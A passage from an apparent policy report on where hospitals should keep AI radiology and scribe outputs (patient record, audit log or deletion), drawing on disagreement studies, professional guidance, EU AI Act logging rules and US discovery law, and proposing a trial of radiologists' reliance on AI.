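| Disclosure to the patient after review | No | Yes |
| AI mark on a signed visit note | No requirement | No requirement |

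A Texas physician can't avoid disclosure by reviewing more carefully, so she has no reason to exaggerate her review, but she does have a reason to argue that her software isn't diagnostic. A scribe that only summarises the conversation may fall outside the disclosure requirement, but it is less clear whether one that also proposes a diagnosis or a plan does. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and regulators can suspend the licence of someone who breaks the law three times.

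The wording of the Texas standard of review became less demanding as the bill developed. An earlier analysis from the Texas Legislature describes a duty to ensure that the data "is accurate and properly managed". The final text instead requires review consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. A physician who follows those standards has complied even if she misses an error. This makes her accountable for the process, and people who know the accepted procedure can meet that kind of requirement without much thought.

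Official guidance elsewhere also relies on review by the clinician. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of documents on AI scribes, found that the documents agreed most clearly on the need for this review. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, requires physicians to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record. But a clinician's signature shows only that she accepted responsibility for the text. Neither the California nor the Texas section requires the clinic to keep the AI's original draft, and without it a later reader can't tell what the clinician corrected.

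## What hospitals should keep, where, and who should see it

Saving every AI output in the patient record would fill it with disagreements between the AI and the radiologist, and in most of them the AI would be wrong or the difference wouldn't matter. Hospitals should probably keep the full output in an audit log, put only the findings a radiologist has accepted in the patient record, and record her own reading before she sees the AI's. The main reason is that these practices would help hospitals investigate errors and monitor the AI, and researchers have barely measured how they affect reliance.

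### How many disagreements a hospital would store

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) ran commercial software on 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already reported. The software analysed the images and the reports with separate algorithms, and flagged important findings that it detected in an image but not in its report. It flagged 5,289 X-rays (21%). A radiologist employed by the vendor judged that 47 of these, about 1 in 113, showed a missed finding that could affect the patient's care. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47, most of them lung nodules. They rejected the other 12, usually because the finding wasn't clearly there or hadn't changed since an earlier scan.

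Many of the remaining 5,242 disagreements were AI errors, and some came from the wording of the reports. In a sample of 529 flagged X-rays, 94 reports used general phrases such as "known extensive disease", which an algorithm can't easily match to a specific finding. But the true number of misses could be higher than 35, because the vendor's radiologist spent about three seconds on each case and couldn't see earlier images. The hospitals then checked only the 47 cases that this first review selected.

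A more detailed comparison produces even more disagreement. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CT scans. The two differed on 546 scans (84%) in the number, size, type or location of lung nodules. For 340 of these, the researchers judged that the difference could change the patient's care. An experienced chest radiologist reviewed the discrepant scans and agreed with the original report in all but two.

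The reviewer saw the report and the AI output together, and so may have favoured a colleague's opinion. The count of 340 may also be too high. The researchers generally treated solid nodules as important if they measured at least 6 mm, but two of their examples of important nodules that the AI missed measured 4 mm and 2 mm. Even so, the radiologists had the AI output when they wrote their reports and evidently didn't follow much of it.

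*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) analysed chest X-rays of 9,775 patients at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam, read with an AI tool. For 26.6% of patients, the AI and the radiologist disagreed about whether there was any finding at all. The paper reports an average disagreement rate of 6.5%, although the rates it lists average 5.3%. This average looks low because it is the rate for each type of finding, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung, and not for each X-ray. Adding up the rates for the specific findings gives about 80 disagreements per 100 patients, although some categories overlap. One radiologist read more than 99% of the X-rays, so these figures mostly describe one person's habits.

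| Study | When radiologists could see the AI output | Cases with a disagreement | Result of later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topff and colleagues, 25,104 chest X-rays | After signing the report | 21% | 35 confirmed misses |
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues, 650 chest CTs | While reading | 84% | Reviewer disagreed with 2 reports |
| Sanchez and colleagues, 9,775 patients' chest X-rays | While reading | At least 27% | No review |

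None of these studies varied whether the hospital kept the AI output, so they don't show how an archive would affect radiologists' decisions. They do show how much conflict an archive would contain.

In a lawsuit, the patient's lawyer would show jurors the one disagreement in which the AI was right. If the hospital had kept and reviewed its other disagreements, and its rates matched the Dutch ones, it could answer that fewer than one in 100 involved a miss that mattered. It would not have this figure if it had saved the AI's marks without reviewing them. The figure would be more relevant than the AI's general error rate because it covers only findings that radiologists had left out of their reports.

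### What professional guidance recommends

The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) wrote a practice parameter for imaging AI. The College's Council approved it at the College's 2026 annual meeting, in early May (SIIM, 2026).

In a draft of its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the American College of Radiology asks practices to consider whether AI output should go straight into the patient's record or only after a qualified user has reviewed it, and whether radiologists will report their disagreements with the AI. The College advises against permanently storing or communicating AI output unless a qualified user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process.

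Under the draft, practices can choose whether to monitor how often clinicians override the AI. The American College of Radiology later put firmer text to its Council, in which practices are asked to log acceptances, rejections and overrides in a standard form. The College marked that text as not for quotation or citation, and the Council may have changed the wording before approving it.

It isn't clear whether a mark that a radiologist has examined and rejected counts as "incorporated". If only accepted marks count, the patient's file will show where the AI and the radiologist agreed but not where they disagreed. The radiologist would then avoid a visible conflict in the file, and Bernstein and his colleagues think such conflict pushed the radiologists in their study towards wrong AI results. But nobody could reconstruct an error from the file alone, so the advice makes sense only if the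 practice also keeps a log. The College's advice is expert opinion, and the draft contains no evidence on how storage affects reliance.

The College states that its parameters are not meant to set a legal standard of care, and cautions against using them in lawsuits. Courts sometimes treat such guidelines as relevant anyway. A footnote to the draft cites a 2013 case in which the Iowa Supreme Court relied on a similar disclaimer. But it also cites a 2003 Arizona case in which a concurring opinion called published guidelines useful for determining the standard of care.

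In its 2026 consultation draft, the Royal College of Radiologists focuses on how AI output appears on screen, including marks that can be switched on and off and declarations of accuracy. It sets no period for keeping the output. It advises only trainees to form their own opinion before they see the AI's.

The College treats trainees differently mainly for educational reasons, but experienced radiologists might benefit from the same protection, since wrong suggestions also misled the very experienced readers in Dratsch's experiment. In the rare case where the AI result arrives after a qualified radiologist has reported, the College warns about anchoring and advises the radiologist to reassess the findings independently.

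Caffery, Rotemberg and colleagues (2021) conclude in *The Role of DICOM in Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease* that AI output belongs in the medical record, citing research in which it influenced even experienced dermatologists. They would also store the reduced-size copy of the photograph that the algorithm analysed, which may measure only 224 by 224 pixels, and any map of the image areas that influenced the output.

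The AI's possible influence on a clinician's decision is a good reason to keep its output somewhere, but not necessarily in the patient's file. Caffery and colleagues also cite a joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, which calls for storage that allows people to investigate errors and check whether the AI's performance is declining. An audit log can do both. The argument from influence also applies only to output that a clinician saw before deciding. In the Dutch study, the AI ran after the radiologists had signed their reports, so it couldn't have influenced them.

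Bernardo Bizzo and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital have proposed separating storage from access, according to Health Imaging. A core archive would hold all the AI's data, with version details and a log of what radiologists did with each result. A second level would give radiologists the images and data they need to review a patient's earlier scans. A third would be open to patients and the rest of their care team. This is also expert opinion, but it is clearer than the two Colleges are about who should see what.

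Jay Parikh and Frank Lexa note in *Radiologist burnout* that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on images in PACS, and that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with the AI's false alarms. Parikh and Lexa think these explanations slow radiologists down and cause resentment, but they didn't measure either effect.

### Logging and human oversight under the EU AI Act

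The European Union's AI Act will give hospitals less choice about logs. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must certify before sale. The software in the Dutch study was a class IIb device, which normally needs this certification.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor performance. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Act doesn't list what a medical AI log must contain. A log could therefore probably comply without recording whether the radiologist accepted the AI's finding, which a hospital needs to know to study reliance.

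Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or override their output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Knowing that an AI wrote a draft may not protect patients much, since the physicians in Biro's simulation knew this and still missed most errors. The Act doesn't require clinicians to form their own opinion before they see the AI's advice.

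These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date for high-risk AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The previous date was 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

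The duties may change again before they reach hospitals. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate revision of medical device law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. Under the proposal, AI medical devices would no longer have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later. The Omnibus left devices subject to both the AI Act and medical device law, and MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, now sees the revision as the main chance to change that. A hospital that buys AI before 2028 should ask for a useful log in the contract rather than rely on the Act to make the manufacturer provide one.

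### Whether a court can demand the log

A court can still order a hospital to disclose AI output that is kept in a separate log instead of the patient's file. In US federal cases, each side can generally demand relevant electronic records unless a privilege protects them or the request is out of proportion to the case. Most states have similar rules. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a malpractice case, a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trail of a patient's electronic record, which shows who opened or changed the record and when. A log of AI outputs is a different kind of record, but a patient whose radiologist missed a cancer would have an obvious reason to request it.

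Some quality-review material is privileged in the United States. Federal law protects certain information that hospitals gather for patient safety organisations, and many states protect peer review, though the details vary. These protections usually don't cover records that a hospital creates in the ordinary course of care, so a reviewer's later opinion that a colleague missed a nodule has a better chance of protection than the AI's original output. Calling the log "quality improvement" may not protect that output.

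Patients may be able to obtain the output without suing. US privacy rules give them access to records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. Those records could include an AI finding that a radiologist consulted, even if the hospital stored it outside the clinical file.

### Four options compared

| | Keep in the patient record | Keep only in an audit log | Delete | Record a first reading before showing the AI |
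|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely effect on reliance** | Slightly more agreement with wrong output | Unknown; may depend on who reads the log | Slightly less agreement with wrong output | Possibly less deference, but some readers still switch to wrong answers |
| **Evidence on reliance** | Clinicians' decisions: one experiment, five radiologists | No direct evidence | The same experiment | Clinicians' decisions: one study, six radiologists |
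| **Investigating errors** | Easy if the hospital also saves the software version | Easy if entries can be traced to patients | Difficult; requires the original software version | Shows whether the radiologist changed her mind after seeing the AI |
| **Monitoring the AI** | Possible but laborious | Easy | Impossible, unless the hospital counts results first | Shows the AI's influence, if the hospital also keeps its output |
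| **Patients' access** | Direct, if the hospital releases the images | On request at best | None | Depends on where the hospital keeps the reading |
| **Legal exposure** | Jurors may see a warning that the radiologist rejected | Similar, if a court orders disclosure | Loss of helpful evidence and a possible spoliation claim | Lower in a study of mock jurors |

The evidence on reliance is too weak to decide between the first three options. In Bernstein's experiment, the difference between keeping and deleting was about three errors in 60 readings. Deletion would need a much larger benefit than that to justify losing records that help hospitals investigate errors and notice when the AI gets worse. The choice between the patient record and a log is closer. A log makes monitoring easier and keeps hundreds or thousands of mostly wrong marks away from later readers, but it also makes it harder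 for patients and other doctors to find out what the AI reported.

A log kept outside the patient's file could still put as much pressure on clinicians as the file does if they think managers use it to judge them. In its draft, the American College of Radiology suggests that override rates could help identify users who need more training. This is risky when the AI is often wrong. On the 650 chest CTs, the reviewer thought the radiologists were right on 544 of the 546 scans where they differed from the AI. A manager who treated a high override rate as a sign of poor performance would have sent these radiologists for training without good reason.

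Even with a first reading, the hospital still has to decide what to do with the AI's output afterwards. A first reading also takes time, and its benefit to patients is uncertain, since radiologists in Pesapane's study often switched to the AI's wrong answer even after making one. But a hospital can't detect such changes unless it records the first reading.

### A chest X-ray tool in practice

Suppose a general hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year and buys a tool that labels each one "normal" or "abnormal" and marks anything suspicious. At the rates found at the general hospital in the Dutch study, the AI output would differ from the radiologists' reports on about 4,000 X-rays, and about 21 of these would contain an important finding that the radiologist had missed. The Dutch radiologists hadn't seen the AI output. Radiologists who see it would correct some of their misses and adopt some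 of the AI's errors, so the real numbers would differ.

For the first reading, the radiologist opens the X-ray with the AI's marks hidden. She clicks "normal" or "abnormal" and marks anything suspicious. The software saves her answer with the time, then shows the AI's result. If this takes five seconds per X-ray, it adds about 28 hours a year to the department's work.

Urgent findings need an exception. If the AI suspects a pneumothorax, the X-ray should move to the top of the worklist, and the radiologist will probably guess why. The hospital can hide the reason, but it can't make her first reading fully independent of the AI without delaying urgent cases.

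If a clinician's final answer differs from her first, she chooses a short reason. She doesn't have to explain why she rejected the AI's verdict. At 20 seconds each, explaining the 4,000 disagreements would take the department about 22 hours a year. Most of that time would be spent explaining the AI's mistakes, and agreeing with the AI would become the easier choice.

The patient's file should hold the signed report, which states that the radiologist used AI. It should also hold the AI's marks that she accepted, in a layer that later readers can switch off. Marks she rejected should stay out of the file, but she can mention one in the report if it would help the next doctor, for example by explaining that a line near the edge of the lung is a skin fold.

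The **audit log** records the software version and its full output for every X-ray, including those on which the software found nothing. It also records the radiologist's first and final readings and when she first saw the output. The hospital keeps these entries as long as it keeps the images. The AI Act's minimum of six months would be too short, because a missed cancer can take more than a year to be discovered, as many did in Ikeda's study.

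Each radiologist can look up her own entries in the log, and a small quality team can see everyone's. Managers can see how the tool performs, but not how often named radiologists override it. The hospital tells patients that the log exists and how to request their results.

The hospital could also send de-identified data to Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry. A language model extracts the findings from radiologists' reports, and the registry measures how often those findings match the AI's output. Hospitals can compare their figures with national ones and investigate mismatches locally. But this method can't reveal over-reliance, because when a radiologist follows a wrong AI verdict, the registry counts the case as agreement.

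**Review.** If the quality team looks only at disagreements in the hospital's own log, it will also miss cases in which a radiologist wrongly agreed with the AI. The team should also check every X-ray on which a radiologist changed her first reading to match the AI, and a random sample of those on which she and the AI agreed from the start.

Sanchez and colleagues suggest asking the second reader only whether the patient has a particular condition, without revealing the AI's or the first radiologist's conclusion. They simulated a system that did this for every disagreement on an important finding and also changed how the software presents its results. Radiologists' workload rose by 6.7% in the simulation, which used estimated task times, not measured ones.

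If a reviewer worked as fast as the vendor's radiologist in the Dutch study, a first look at 4,000 disagreements would take less than four hours a year, or about ten minutes for each important miss. A more careful look, at 30 seconds per disagreement, would take about 33 hours. Either seems a reasonable amount of time to spend finding 21 missed nodules, pneumothoraces and similar problems.

The team has to review logged disagreements quickly. If a disagreement about a visible nodule goes unexamined for a year, the patient may lose a year of treatment, and the hospital will struggle to explain in court why nobody looked. When the team confirms a miss, the radiologist amends the report and the hospital contacts the patient.

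### A trial that hospitals could run

This arrangement assumes that radiologists agree with wrong AI verdicts at least as often when the verdicts are kept in the patient's file as when they are kept in a log. Hospitals could test this without deleting anything. In some weeks, each radiologist would see a notice beside every verdict saying that the hospital will keep it in the patient's file. In other weeks, the notice would say that the hospital will keep it only in the audit log. The order would be random for each radiologist.

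Wrong verdicts are hard to study in everyday work because they are fairly rare and nobody knows at the time which verdicts are wrong. The hospitals could add old X-rays with known outcomes to the normal worklist under invented names, and give some of them wrong verdicts. The radiologists would agree to this beforehand without knowing which X-rays were tests, and the software would keep the test reports out of anyone's file.

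In Bernstein's experiment, radiologists followed about 68% of the AI's wrong verdicts when they believed the results would stay in the file and about 62% when they believed the results would be deleted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (5.8 points), the trial would need about 1,050 readings of wrong verdicts under each notice, or about 53 radiologists who each read 20 under each notice. The difference between the file and a log may well be smaller than the difference between keeping and deleting, and the trial would then need more radiologists.

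Measuring how often radiologists follow correct verdicts requires a much larger sample. If the AI is right on 90% of X-rays, a fall of 5.8 percentage points in over-reliance brings no overall benefit if the share of correct verdicts that radiologists follow also falls by 0.64 points. That share was about 93% in Bernstein's experiment, and detecting a 0.64-point fall from that level would take roughly 25,000 correct verdicts under each notice.

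Everyday work could supply that many, which test images never could. To find the correct verdicts that radiologists rejected, a reviewer can go through the disagreements in the log and judge who was right, without knowing which notice each radiologist saw. Three hospitals that each take 20,000 chest X-rays a year would collect enough in about 11 months.

In half of the weeks under each notice, radiologists could also record a first reading before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers could then use the same X-rays to test both the notices and the first reading, as long as neither changes the effect of the other. They should report missed disease separately from false alarms and measure how long each reading takes.

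At the end, they should ask the radiologists whether they saw that the notices differed. They should keep those who missed the difference in the main analysis, because some staff would also miss a real change of policy.
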